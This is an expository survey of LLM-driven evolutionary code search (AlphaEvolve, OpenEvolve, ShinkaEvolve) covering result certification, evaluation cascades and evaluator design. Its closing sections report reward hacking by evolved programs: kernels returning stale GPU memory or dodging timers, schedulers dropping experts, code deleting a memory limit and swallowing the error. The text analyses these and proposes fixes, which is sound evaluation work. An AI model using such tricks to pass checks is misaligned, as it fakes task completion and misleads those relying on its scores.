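Another result uses a function made of 600 flat steps of equal width. The problem is to find a non-negative function on an interval of length 1/2 whose autoconvolution (the function combined with a shifted and reversed copy of itself) has as low a peak as possible for its total area. In general, finding the peak of a curve by sampling can miss the highest point. For a function with equal steps, however, the autoconvolution consists of straight segments, so its peak must be at one of the places where two segments meet. With step heights *a*ᵢ, the bound is

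1,200 × maxₖ Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*a*ₖ₋ᵢ / (Σᵢ *a*ᵢ)².

A program can do this finite calculation with fractions. A constant function gives 2, the previous best bound was 1.5098, and AlphaEvolve's step function gives 1.5053.

Packings depend more on numerical precision, because the positions and sizes are usually long decimals and the best packings have many touching pairs. The software company FICO used a conventional optimiser to raise AlphaEvolve's sum of radii for 21 circles in a rectangle from 2.36583213 to 2.36583237, and checked its answer with Google DeepMind's published script. A checking script could produce that gain of 0.00000024 by allowing each radius to be just over 0.00000001 too large. The result may well be right, but when the gain is this small, checking the tolerance is as important as checking the packing.

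### What Google measured on its own systems

In Google's data centres a system called Borg assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, it can't accept another job and those processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a function that ranks the machines available for each job. Let *c* be the job's share of a machine's free processor capacity and *m* its share of the free memory. The function is

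−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the function favours machines where the job would take equal fractions of the free processors and free memory. If a job would take half the free processors and half the free memory of one machine, the score is −3. If it would take half the free processors but only a tenth of the free memory of another, the score is −5.8, so Borg ranks the first machine higher.

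Borg removes machines that can't run the job before the function ranks the rest, so the function cannot put a job where it doesn't fit, just as FunSearch's packing rules could not overfill a bin. This filter doesn't guarantee that the function saves resources. During the search, AlphaEvolve scored functions in a simulator built on past workloads. The researchers tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it on all of Google's machines. Measurements there agreed with the simulator and showed an average saving of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. The function had been in use for more than a year when Novikov and colleagues announced the results on 14 May 2025.

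Agreement between a simulator and real machines is good evidence, since a flaw that the search exploited in the simulator would be unlikely to produce the same saving on real machines. But the white paper gives no margin of error for the 0.7 per cent, and it doesn't explain how the researchers estimated what the old function would have achieved on the same jobs once every machine had switched.

Another project sped up a kernel, a low-level routine that multiplies large matrices on Google's TPU chips when Gemini models are trained. The kernel divides each matrix into tiles, and AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the tile sizes. The rule doesn't change the mathematical operation, so the researchers regard the kernel as correct by construction. They timed it on real TPUs. They used half of the matrix shapes they had collected in the search, and the other half to test whether the rule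 generalised.

The evolved rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The two figures are consistent if the kernel accounts for about a twentieth of training time. The 23 per cent average covers all kernels, and the white paper does not report the held-out shapes separately, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from fitting the shapes used in the search. The saving in human effort is reported even less precisely, as several months in the white paper and weeks in the announcement.

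AlphaEvolve had more room to introduce errors when it edited the code for FlashAttention, a fast method for a central calculation in language models, because it changed instructions that a compiler had generated for graphics processors. The researchers compared every version with the original on random inputs, but such a test can easily miss a rare fault. A program that is wrong on one input in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 random tests, and a search that rewards speed may favour a program that skips the rare case. Human experts therefore examined the final version and, according to the white paper, confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs. The kernel ran 32 per cent faster, and the steps before and after it ran 15 per cent faster. Novikov and colleagues do not claim to have put the new version into use.

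AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. The change had to pass verification that the circuit still worked, and TPU designers confirmed it. Google integrated it into an upcoming chip. The white paper gives no figure for the saving in area or power, and the researchers acknowledge that software used later in chip design independently found the same improvement. The verification supports the circuit's correctness, but the final chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

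On 7 May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published an update on Google DeepMind's website. They reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, and Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, described a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that had gone directly into their silicon. The update does not identify the circuit or give a measurement for it. It also does not repeat the 0.7 per cent figure for scheduling, so it is not evidence that the saving has lasted.

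The update also claims that AlphaEvolve reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20 per cent, and that it took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, work that had previously taken months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4 per cent. The update describes no evaluators or held-out tests for any of these claims. A company can measure its own database traffic or driving distances accurately, but outsiders have less to examine than they had for the 2025 results.

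The table ranks the headline results of 2025 by the strength of their certification, from strongest to weakest.

| Result | Evidence that the output is valid | Evidence for the gain | Who can repeat the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 multiplications | 4,096 exact equations | Number of terms | Anyone |
| 593 spheres | 175,528 integer comparisons and a proof | Number of points | Anyone |
| Circle packings | Published script, within its numerical precision | Sum of the radii | Anyone |
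| Data-centre scheduling | Borg offers only machines that can run the job | Unseen workloads, then measurements on all machines | Google |
| TPU matrix kernel | Tile sizes leave the operation unchanged | Timings on real chips, half the shapes held out | Google |
| FlashAttention | Random inputs, then expert review | Timings | Google |
| TPU circuit | Verification and designers' review | No published figure | Google |

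This section orders the four engineering results by a judgement of how well the evidence supports each claim as a whole. Scheduling comes first because measurements outside the simulator confirmed the gain. The circuit may be the most thoroughly verified of the four, but it comes last because there is very little evidence that AlphaEvolve's change made a difference.

### Whether a result is new

An evaluator can confirm that an object is valid and score it correctly without information about whether someone has already found a better one. The researchers supply the previous record, and if it is wrong, they can mistake a known result for a discovery.

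A published record can be correct but rounded, which can make a later improvement look larger than it is. In one problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, the published upper bound was 0.353, and AlphaEvolve reached 0.3521. Novikov and colleagues recalculated the earlier solution and found that it gave 0.3523, which its authors had rounded up. They reported the smaller improvement. The gain would have looked more than four times as large against the published figure.

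The main dispute concerned matrix multiplication. Novikov and colleagues wrote that getting below rank 49 had been an open problem for 56 years in arithmetic such as that of the real or complex numbers. MaplePrimes objected that this gave the wrong impression, because Winograd had published a method in 1968 that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, and Waksman had reduced the number to 46 in 1970. Winograd's method uses the identity

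*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂.

The last two products each involve only one matrix, so the method can calculate them once and reuse them across a row or column. It needs 8 + 8 + 32 = 48 multiplications.

But expanding the brackets gives *b*₂*a*₂, and the identity needs *a*₂*b*₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers but usually not for matrices, so the method fails when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's both work on blocks, so a program can apply them repeatedly to matrices of any size. Novikov and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote, acknowledging that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but explaining that these methods are not tensor decompositions and cannot be applied recursively. An earlier wording, preserved in the Lean community's chat archive, describes Strassen's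 result simply as "an algorithm with 49 multiplications", while the version of 16 May 2025 uses the term rank. The distinction is also accepted on MaplePrimes. The claim to novelty holds in its precise form, but the looser claim that nobody had multiplied 4 × 4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications is false.

Used repeatedly on *n* × *n* matrices, Strassen's method needs a number of multiplications that grows as *n* to the power 2.8074. AlphaEvolve's scheme reduces the power to 2.7925, but theoretical methods already reach 2.3713. The scheme's practical value also depends on its additions, and MaplePrimes counts 1,264 of them before any simplification, against 318 for Strassen's. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, pointed out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. He therefore estimated that the scheme needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications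 for matrices of real numbers, more than Strassen's 49.

That objection was valid for AlphaEvolve's scheme but was soon overcome. In June 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) gave a scheme with 48 multiplications and only rational weights. Epoch AI still lists 48 as the best known rank for both complex and rational numbers. For multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 6 matrix, the white paper notes that other researchers had found a scheme with the same rank of 90 at about the same time.

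Nobody in these exchanges disputes that the 593 spheres fit, but Davis doubts that the extra sphere matters much. The proven upper limit in 11 dimensions is 868, so moving from 592 to 593 closes 0.36 per cent of the gap to that limit, and he finds the methods behind the earlier record more interesting mathematically. He adds that he is not a mathematician and that experts may disagree. In 2026 *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* surpassed the record, reporting 604 spheres.

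Some of the packing records were beaten much sooner. ZIB, a research institute in Berlin, reports that a team using FICO's optimiser beat several of AlphaEvolve's results within weeks, including circle packings and arrangements of points that keep the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance low. This weakens the inference that a record that had stood until May 2025 must have been hard to beat, since an established method could beat it once someone tried. It doesn't make AlphaEvolve's packings less valid or show that they weren't new at the time.

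Davis also criticised the developers for publishing the problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record but not the larger number on which it didn't, and for giving little information about the human effort, computing time and failed attempts behind each success. The verified constructions are valid without this information, but readers need it to estimate how well AlphaEvolve would do on a new problem. Georgiev and colleagues supplied part of it in November 2025, in a study of 67 problems. They included failures and reported that preparation usually took up to a few hours per problem.

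## Evaluation cascades: testing cheaply first

An evaluation cascade prevents a search from spending hours of computation on a program that crashes in the first second. It can reduce the search's total computation several-fold, and it keeps broken programs out of the population. It offers little protection against exploits, because an exploit that passes every stage is still accepted.

### How different systems set up the stages

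AlphaEvolve's evaluation cascade is optional. According to its white paper, the user supplies sets of increasingly difficult test cases, and a program moves on to the next set only if it does well enough on all the earlier ones. AlphaEvolve also runs new programs on a small scale before the main tests to catch faulty ones early.

OpenEvolve's cascade_evaluation setting turns on testing in several stages, which its documentation recommends as a way to save money. The user writes the evaluator as a Python file. The evaluator returns named scores, such as performance and correctness, and can also return error messages and warnings. OpenEvolve adds those messages to the next prompt, so even a program that fails can help the model avoid the same mistake.

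Dria's *towards open evolutionary agents* describes a three-stage evaluation for OpenEvolve, in which each program goes through a quick validation, then a performance test, then the full evaluation. This setup was used on 30 tasks from AlgoTune, a benchmark that scores programs by how much they speed up a calculation. *CodeEvolve* describes a simpler design, in which each program runs once in a sandbox with time and memory limits and gets a fitness of zero if it fails.

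The most detailed account of a cascade in use comes from Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache, or KV cache. The cache can take up more memory than the model itself. The researchers used OpenEvolve to evolve eviction policies, which are rules for choosing the tokens to discard. They scored each policy by how well a model with the reduced cache did on RULER, a benchmark of 13 long-text tasks, such as finding a fact hidden in a long passage. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the cascade has three stages:

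- Stage 0 checks that the program is valid Python and that its imports work. Nearly every program passes.
- Stage 1 tests the policy on 2 per cent of the benchmark and requires a score of at least 45.
- Stage 2 uses a larger sample, 5 or 10 per cent of the benchmark depending on the run. Only programs that survive it can enter the archive that supplies later parents.

The fitness of a surviving program is 0.25*S*₁ + 0.75*S*₂, where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are its scores in Stages 1 and 2. These weights are close to those of a plain average over all the questions, which would be about 0.29 and 0.71 if Stage 2 uses 5 per cent of the benchmark and the samples don't overlap. Programs can still overfit to Stage 2 because its score guides the search, although Poudel and colleagues call it "held-out".

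### What a cascade saves

Let *c*₁ be the cost of a quick test, *c*₂ the cost of the full test, and *p* the share of programs that pass the quick test. Giving every program the full test costs *c*₂ per program. With a cascade, the average is *c*₁ + *pc*₂, so the search becomes cheaper by a factor of

*c*₂ / (*c*₁ + *pc*₂) = 1 / (*c*₁/*c*₂ + *p*).

Suppose a search produces 10,000 programs, the quick test takes one minute, the full test takes 60 minutes, and 12 per cent of programs pass the quick test. The quick tests take 10,000 minutes, and the full tests on the 1,200 programs that pass take 72,000. The total is 82,000 minutes, compared with 600,000 without a cascade. On 100 machines, that is about 14 hours instead of more than four days.

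The saving shrinks quickly if the quick test is expensive or most programs pass it. This table shows how many times cheaper the search becomes:

| Cost of quick test relative to full test | 12% pass | 35% pass | 90% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/60 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1/5 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

In the bottom right cell, the cascade costs more than it saves.

Poudel and colleagues estimate that their cascade cut the compute for their longest run about eightfold, with about 12 per cent of programs passing the quick tests in Stage 1. That is roughly 1/0.12, the reduction they would get if Stage 1 took no time. But they report that Stage 1 took 60 to 90 seconds and Stage 2 took 300 to 450, a ratio of about one to five. At that ratio, the reduction would be about threefold compared with running Stage 2 on every program.

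The saving may have been even smaller, because two appendices give different figures for the share of programs that pass Stage 1. One gives 12 per cent. The other gives 30 to 40 per cent, with 12 per cent surviving the whole cascade. If about 35 per cent went on to Stage 2, the search was only 1.8 times cheaper.

A fixed threshold also saves less as the programs improve. The run that produced the published policy took about 8.5 minutes per iteration, about the time needed to write one program and run both stages, so most programs in that run probably reached Stage 2. The run started from a policy that scored about 91, and a small change to such a policy would rarely bring its score below the threshold of 45.

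If two tests reject programs independently, a cascade takes less time on average when it starts with the test that takes less time per rejection. A one-second check that rejects 2 per cent of programs takes 50 seconds per rejection, while a 60-second benchmark that rejects 65 per cent takes about 92. The check should therefore come first, even though it rarely rejects a program. For this reason, quick, exact checks of the output usually belong at the front of a cascade.

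### Good programs that fail the quick test

Raising the threshold saves more computation but rejects more good programs. Suppose the best program so far answers 91 per cent of all possible questions correctly, and a new one would answer 92 per cent. If the quick test uses 100 random questions, the new program is practically certain to pass a threshold of 45 correct answers but has about an 18 per cent chance of failing a threshold of 90.

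Such losses can add up over several stages. If three stages each wrongly reject 10 per cent of true improvements, and their errors are independent, 72.9 per cent of the improvements survive (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The figure rises to 90 per cent if all three stages reject the same improvements, and falls to 70 per cent if each rejects a different tenth of the original improvements.

Adding more questions to the quick test reduces errors from bad luck, but it doesn't help when the quick test measures something different from the full test. Suppose the current algorithm takes *n*² steps on an input of size *n*, and a new one takes 100*n*. On an input of size 50, the current algorithm takes 2,500 steps and the new one 5,000. On an input of size 1,000, the current one takes a million steps and the new one 100,000. A quick test on small inputs would reject the better algorithm every time.

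FunSearch's bin packing results show a milder version of this effect. The evolved rule beat best fit by a small margin on the shortest lists and by about five times that margin on lists of 1,000 items. A cascade that required a clear win on short lists could have rejected the rule.

A test can also be too mild to expose a policy's weaknesses. Poudel and colleagues ran their first four searches with policies that discarded only 12 per cent of the cache. The fourth search produced a policy that scored 85.5 at that setting, but it fell about 20 points behind existing methods when it had to discard 25 per cent, and about 40 points behind at 83 per cent. A larger sample at the original setting would not have revealed this. They found it by testing the policy at other settings, and then moved the search to 83 per cent.

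Users can estimate how many good programs a cascade loses by running the full test on a random sample of the rejected ones. In the example with 10,000 programs, 8,800 fail the quick test. Fully testing 1 per cent of them would take another 5,280 minutes, adding about 6 per cent to the total testing time. This would show whether the quick test often rejects good programs, but would not detect the occasional rejection of an exceptional one. Even if none of the 88 sampled programs were an improvement, up to about 300 of the rejected programs, or 3 per cent, could plausibly be improvements.

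### Which score to store

Storing scores from different tests on one scale can rank programs in the wrong order, because a program that stops early is scored on an easier test than one that finishes. Suppose a program needs 50 points on a quick test to reach a harder one. Program A scores 45 and stops, while program B scores 60 and then gets 30 on the harder test. If the database stores each program's latest score, A ranks above B despite doing worse on the only test they both took, and the search would favour programs that fail early.

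Poudel and colleagues avoid this by keeping programs that stop early out of the archive. OpenEvolve users can write a similar rule by supplying a function that decides whether a program may enter the population.

Another solution is to give a program zero for every test it doesn't reach. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75 for the two tests, A gets 11.25 and B gets 15 + 22.5 = 37.5. As long as no test gives negative scores, a program that stops early can never outrank one that continues, because it scores less than 12.5, a quarter of the threshold, and any program that continues scores at least that much.

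This second method keeps weak programs as possible parents, which matters when none of them can pass yet. Poudel and colleagues started one run from a very different kind of policy, and after 500 iterations the best program had scored only 6.2, below the threshold of 45. They conclude that small edits to the code can't bridge the gap between such different kinds of policy. Their archive rule may also have contributed, because under it the system discards a program that scores 6 just as it discards one that scores 0, so small early improvements can't build up.

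### Exploits that satisfy every stage

With the same thresholds, a cascade accepts exactly the programs that would pass if the evaluator ran every stage on every program, so it catches an exploit only if at least one stage does. In some of Poudel and colleagues' runs, a policy that discarded nothing passed every stage because no stage counted how many tokens the policy kept.

Three stages may give little more protection than one, because they often use the same checking code on larger and larger samples. An exploit that gets past that code at one size will often get past it at the others. If each stage independently let through 10 per cent of exploits, only 0.1 per cent would pass all three, but with shared code the figure could remain close to 10 per cent.

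A cascade can increase the share of exploits among the programs that remain. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 programs contain an exploit that passes every stage, while 12 per cent of the legitimate programs pass. About 1,199 legitimate programs and all 10 exploits remain, so the share of exploits rises from 0.1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. These 10 programs may well have the highest scores.

More tests of the same kind don't help if the score rewards the wrong thing. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve to improve the prompts of LLM judges that read a trace, a record of what an AI agent did, and score some aspect of it, such as the quality of the agent's plan. The same judge can give the same trace different scores on different runs, so they evolved prompts to reduce the standard deviation of the scores across repeated runs.

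If consistency were the only goal, a judge that gave every trace the same score would be perfect. A cascade might run each judge twice on one trace, then five times on each of 15 traces. All 77 runs of the constant judge would agree, so it would pass both stages with the best possible result.

The two-run stage wouldn't be much use against ordinary random noise either. If a judge gives a trace a score of 1 on 70 per cent of runs and 2/3 on the rest, its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Two runs would still agree 58 per cent of the time, so the judge would often look perfectly consistent. The 15-trace stage would almost certainly expose the noise, but the two-run stage would mainly catch prompts that don't work at all.

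Jia and colleagues also measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between runs with the overall variation in scores. Alpha equals 1 for perfect agreement and is undefined when every score is the same, so a judge can't get a high alpha by always giving the same score. For the plan quality judge, the evolved prompt raised alpha from 0.628 to 0.814 and reduced the average standard deviation from 0.171 to 0.078. These results show that the evolved judge distinguishes between traces more consistently. Checking whether its scores are correct requires comparing them with human scores.

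### Google's three tiers and partial credit

Google Cloud's advice to AlphaEvolve customers divides tests by purpose. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* describes three tiers:

| Tier | What it tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Whether the program can and should run | Syntax, compile time, security review |
| Verification | Whether it works correctly and obeys the constraints | Unit tests, functional tests |
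| Evaluation | How well it performs | Direct measurement, simulation, validation data |

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* puts validation first, and a program that fails it skips the tests that need more compute. The customer's evaluator should give the failed program a score like −10,000 or −100,000 so that AlphaEvolve ignores the program. The evaluator can also return the type of failure and the logs for engineers to read later. AlphaEvolve doesn't use these to guide the search, but OpenEvolve can put error messages into its next prompt.

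Testing correctness separately from performance can reject a fast program that gives wrong answers. If the tiers only ran one benchmark at several sizes, that program could look better at each larger size. The tiers still depend on the customer's tests, so an exploit that none of those tests covers will pass all three tiers.

Google Cloud's advice on verification is more questionable. It recommends returning the number or percentage of tests passed, so that a program that passes four out of five gets 0.8 instead of no score. It also recommends treating even hard constraints as soft penalties that grow with the distance from a valid solution. This gives the search more information, because a nearly correct program ranks above a completely wrong one. But a program that breaks a rule can also outrank a valid one if the rest of its score outweighs the penalty.

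If the final score is the share of tests passed multiplied by the speed-up, a correct program that runs 1.5 times as fast as the original scores 1.5. A program that skips a difficult case, fails one test in five and runs three times as fast scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The search then continues from the incorrect program because it has the higher score.

The KV cache results show how hard it can be to set a soft penalty. Suppose policies are supposed to keep only 12 per cent of the tokens, and a policy that keeps more receives a penalty. Poudel and colleagues tested several policies at different cache sizes, so their results show how much a policy would gain by keeping 20 per cent instead. This table uses their scores for a Llama model with 4,096-token prompts. FRC is the policy their search produced, and the other two are existing methods.

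| Policy | Score with 12% kept | Score with 20% kept | Gain per extra percentage point kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRC | 84.5 | 92.9 | 1.1 |
| ChunkKV | 69.2 | 88.2 | 2.4 |
| ExpectedAttention | 42.3 | 68.5 | 3.3 |

With a penalty of 2 points per extra percentage point, FRC would lose points by exceeding the limit, but ChunkKV would still gain 3 and ExpectedAttention about 10. A penalty of 4 would be enough to prevent a gain for all three at this cache size, but a new policy might gain more than 4 points per extra percentage point.

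Poudel and colleagues use a strict rule instead. For policies that choose tokens individually, the evaluator requires exactly the permitted number of different tokens, all from the prompt. It treats any other output as invalid, however well the model performs with it. Counting tokens is quick and exact, so there is little reason to replace the limit with a penalty.

The evaluator's rule for policies that keep whole chunks of text is looser, because the permitted number of tokens may not divide evenly into chunks. It requires at least one token, no duplicates, only tokens from the prompt, and the same number for every prompt in a batch. A policy that kept every token could meet these conditions as written, so the limit depends on the code that selects the chunks, which the model must not be able to change. If the evaluator also enforced a maximum size, rounded up to a whole chunk, the limit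 would no longer depend on that code.

A search can give partial credit without letting an invalid program outscore a correct one. If a program passes only a share *f* of the correctness tests, its score can be *f* − 1, which is always negative. If it passes them all, its score can be its speed-up, which is always positive. A program that passes four out of five tests then gets −0.2, one that passes none gets −1, and the correct program in the earlier example gets 1.5. This still ranks failing programs by the share of tests they pass, but no speed-up can make up for a failed test.

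Google Cloud also suggests a penalty of −10,000 or −100,000 in the verification tier to prevent reward hacking. Customers could apply this penalty to exploits and give partial credit for mistakes. But the evaluator would have to distinguish the two, and a program may fail to handle a case because of an oversight or because selection has favoured a shortcut. The evaluator doesn't need to make this distinction if it ranks every program that fails a correctness test below every program that passes them all, at least for failures that the tests detect.

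## Programs that beat the scorer in code-optimisation tasks, 2025–2026

When a search optimises code for speed or cost, the easiest way for a program to raise its score is often to skip part of the work. The evaluator has to confirm that the program did the whole job before rewarding it. Evolved programs have passed this check without doing so in GPU programming, load balancing and memory management, usually because the evaluator did not test a requirement or let the program control part of its own score.

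### Kernels that computed nothing

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors (GPUs). AlphaEvolve had sped up similar kernels for Google. Sakana's system starts from operations in PyTorch, a popular neural-network library that comes with ready-made kernels. Language models translate these operations into CUDA kernels, and an evolutionary search then makes the kernels faster. Sakana tested the system on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks.

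The evaluator in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) compared each kernel's output with that of the PyTorch version, which a valid kernel must match, and timed both programs. The paper reported speed-ups of up to 381 times for instance normalisation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, but the median was 1.34 times over all 250 tasks and 1.52 times over the 186 that the system optimised successfully. Lange, Prasad and colleagues also released about 30,000 kernels as a "verified" dataset.

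Readers who tested the kernels soon found that some were cheating. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The newsletter Import AI (2025) likened the exploit to a system marking its own homework. Sakana added that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks, and that the company had since made the evaluation and timing code more robust. *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), a page of notes that reproduces the statement, shows that Sakana credited a reader called main_horse.

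The statement describes the flaw only in general terms, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers, lists an exploit that fits. A kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads its "output" from memory that still holds the correct answer. This can happen as follows:

1. The evaluator runs the PyTorch version, which writes its answer to a block of GPU memory.
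2. The evaluator copies the answer elsewhere and frees the block.
3. The candidate program requests a block of the same size for its own answer. PyTorch reuses freed memory without erasing it, so the candidate may get the same block.
4. The candidate returns the block without computing anything.
5. The evaluator compares the block with the correct answer, and they match.

The evaluator itself put the answer where the candidate could return it, although the final comparison works properly. A kernel that does nothing is extremely fast, so a search for speed will strongly favour it. One repair is to run the candidate before the PyTorch version, on an input no earlier run has used. Another is to overwrite the free memory with meaningless values before the candidate runs.

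The Stanford update also describes programs that call PyTorch's own routines instead of doing the work in a new kernel, and programs that exploit the timer. A GPU works through queues of tasks, called streams, while the main program keeps running. If the evaluator times one stream and the candidate computes on another, the clock can stop before the computation has finished. To prevent this, the evaluator has to wait for every stream to finish before it stops the clock.

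Some false speed-ups are easier to catch because they exceed what the hardware can do. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the standard method takes about 137 billion operations. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, can perform at most about 990 trillion a second at 16-bit precision, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the matrices to and from memory needs at least 0.029 milliseconds. A kernel that appears to finish in less than the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds, is almost certainly not doing the work, unless it uses a method such as Strassen's that needs fewer operations. The test misses smaller cheats. If a correct kernel takes 0.20 milliseconds, one that skips a fifth of the work might take 0.16 and pass.

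### Faults in the tasks themselves

A correct evaluator can still reward a worthless kernel if the task is badly designed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed 43 KernelBench tasks when it re-examined the benchmark. In some, the correct outputs were within the evaluator's tolerance of zero, so a kernel that returned only zeros could pass. Others had the same answer for every input. One example is the mean of a softmax, which turns *n* numbers into *n* positive numbers that sum to 1. The mean is always 1/*n*, so a kernel can return it without reading the input. That kernel is mathematically correct, but its speed doesn't measure how well the system writes kernels.

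The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired most of the faulty tasks and replaced a few, but kept some unusual ones that reflect real use. It also lengthened very short tasks, because launching a kernel can take longer than its computation. The task for ReLU, a simple operation, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

Sakana's later work shows how much these faults can inflate an average speed-up. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks. It appeared to make the code 3.13 times as fast on average, well ahead of a model trained specifically to write kernels. When they excluded the tasks with loopholes, the average fell to 1.49. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

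A few such kernels can distort an average. One false speed-up of 100 times, on a task with no real gain, would add about 0.5 to the average over 200 tasks but barely change the median. Sakana's original median of 1.34 may therefore be closer to the truth than its figure of 381. The figure of 1.49 comes from a different version of the system and a different set of tasks, so it isn't a correction of either.

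Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several inputs and starting states, whereas KernelBench tested only one input configuration per task. It also measures speed in more than one way. On the new benchmark, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's in the forward pass (the calculation that produces a network's output), which is a useful gain but far below the earlier figure of 381 times.

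More than a year after the correction, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with those in Sakana's original archive on 59 problems. The researchers started with the fastest kernel that the archive marked as correct. If it gamed the task or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest. Sakana's project page for the AI CUDA Engineer gives the original speed-ups without mentioning the correction.

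### Missing experts and a deleted memory limit

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, used OpenEvolve and two other open systems, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, on ten problems in computer systems. One problem concerned mixture-of-experts models, which are language models that send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Experts that receive many tokens can overload the GPUs that hold them. The evolved program sets how many copies of each expert to make and which GPUs hold them.

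The evaluator is a 168-line simulator. Half the score is a balance factor, which is the average number of tokens per GPU divided by the number on the busiest GPU. Perfect balance gives 1. The other half rewards the program for rearranging the experts quickly. At first, the evaluator did not require the program to place every expert, and one program got a high balance factor by giving zero weight to 97 per cent of them.

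Leaving out experts can raise a program's balance factor, as an invented example shows. Suppose four GPUs would process 40, 30, 20 and 10 tokens. The balance factor is the average load divided by the maximum, or 25/40 = 0.625. A program could leave out experts until each GPU had 10 tokens. If the simulator counted only those tokens, the balance factor would rise to a perfect 1, although 60 of the 100 tokens would have no expert to process them.

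Cheng and colleagues repaired the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert. Checking that the number of tokens processed equals the number that arrived would also catch tokens lost in other ways. In the reported experiments, ShinkaEvolve found a legitimate algorithm that matched the balance factor of an AI company's unpublished one and took 1.51 milliseconds instead of 19.5.

In another problem, Prism, the program assigns AI models to GPUs as cheaply as possible without exceeding each GPU's memory. Cheng and colleagues let the language model rewrite the whole file, including the variable that held the memory limit. One rewrite deleted the variable, so Python raised an exception when the program tried to use it. An exception normally stops a program, but the evolved code caught it and carried on without applying the limit.

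Restoring the variable would fix that program but leave the evaluator open to the same trick. The evaluator could instead keep its own copy of the limit, add up the sizes of the models on each GPU in the finished assignment, and reject any total above the limit. No exception inside the candidate program could affect that calculation.

Full rewrites caused a similar problem in Cloudcast, where the aim is to copy data from one cloud region to others at the lowest cost. The language model should have changed only the function that finds routes, but it produced a program that did not send some parts of the data, which cut the cost by 90 per cent. The evaluator can catch this by checking that every destination has received every part.

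### Whether smaller edits are safer

Cheng and colleagues conclude that full-file rewrites lead to more frequent and subtler exploits than scoped edits, in which the model replaces only selected passages. They recommend starting with scoped edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, after removing any code that does not need to evolve. They also suggest limiting how many lines an edit can change.

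They base this advice on an informal observation of what happened in Prism and Cloudcast, and the main text does not compare the number of exploits under the two settings. The explanation is plausible, because a model that rewrites everything has more opportunities to remove a safeguard. But the two examples don't show how large the difference is, or whether it holds for other models and tasks.

A direct test would be to run the same tasks many times under each setting and count the runs that contain an exploit. If the true exploit rates were 10 and 30 per cent, about 62 runs per setting would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Most of the researchers' searches cost no more than $15 to $30, so the test would cost less than $4,000.

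Another safeguard is to use only correct programs as parents. ShinkaEvolve does this, while OpenEvolve, according to Cheng and colleagues, has no such rule. But the rule depends on how the evaluator defines correctness. If the evaluator accepts a plan that leaves out 97 per cent of the experts, the program that produced it can still become a parent.

### Replacing the loss function at run time

In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) let a language model change any part of a training program, but their evaluator overwrote the parts the program must not control. They worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Since June 2024, contestants had reduced the time from 45 minutes to just under three.

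The standard is a validation loss of 3.28. At each position in the test text, the trained model assigns a probability *p* to the correct next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, so better predictions give a lower loss. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 3.8 per cent.

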